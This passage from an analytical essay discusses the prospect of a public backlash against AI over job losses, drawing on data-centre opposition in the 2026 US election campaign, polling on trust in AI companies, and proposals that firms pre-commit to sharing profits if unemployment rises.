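The campaign for the November 2026 elections was a partial test, because the rise in unemployment that Hall describes had not begun. In March the rate was 4.3%, roughly its level before the pandemic. Even so, Ortutay and Sanders reported in October that data centres were prominent in major races. Graham Platner, a populist Senate candidate in Maine, said in May that he would support "anything" that slowed their construction. Hall sees merit in the journalist Matthew Yglesias's argument that such opposition is more about construction near people's homes than about AI.

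The campaign shows that data centres, at least, can become an election issue without the rise in unemployment Hall is waiting for. He lists moratoria among the bad policies he fears a backlash would bring, so by his own definition calls for them look like a small backlash. But these calls concern only one part of the AI industry, and voters angry about AI had no obvious party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI. We don't yet know whether a two-point rise in unemployment would produce a broader backlash.

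Hall also claims that AI companies can't write the settlement themselves. He has compared their proposals to an offer made before negotiations begin, and he expects the public to ask for much more once jobs disappear. Instead of a shorter week and a public fund, people would demand bans on AI in whole industries, compulsory worker consent, far higher taxes and action against the largest AI companies. Anthropic's finding of 15% trust in AI companies fits his view that they lack the standing to lead. But distrust of a company doesn't necessarily rule out its proposals. If Congress wanted a public fund, it could use OpenAI's idea without accepting OpenAI's terms.

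Hall would rather have the companies publish data on how AI affects jobs and commit in advance to sharing profits if unemployment passes a set level. The public would have a promise before any crisis, and the companies would pay only if one came. Choosing what to measure is difficult because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed. In a survey Hall cites, economists forecast that even if AI advances rapidly, unemployment would reach only 6%, up 1.7 points from 4.3% in March 2026, while the share of people working or looking for work would fall by more. Millions of people could leave the labour market without setting off a trigger set at a two-point rise in unemployment, so the promise would have to count them too.
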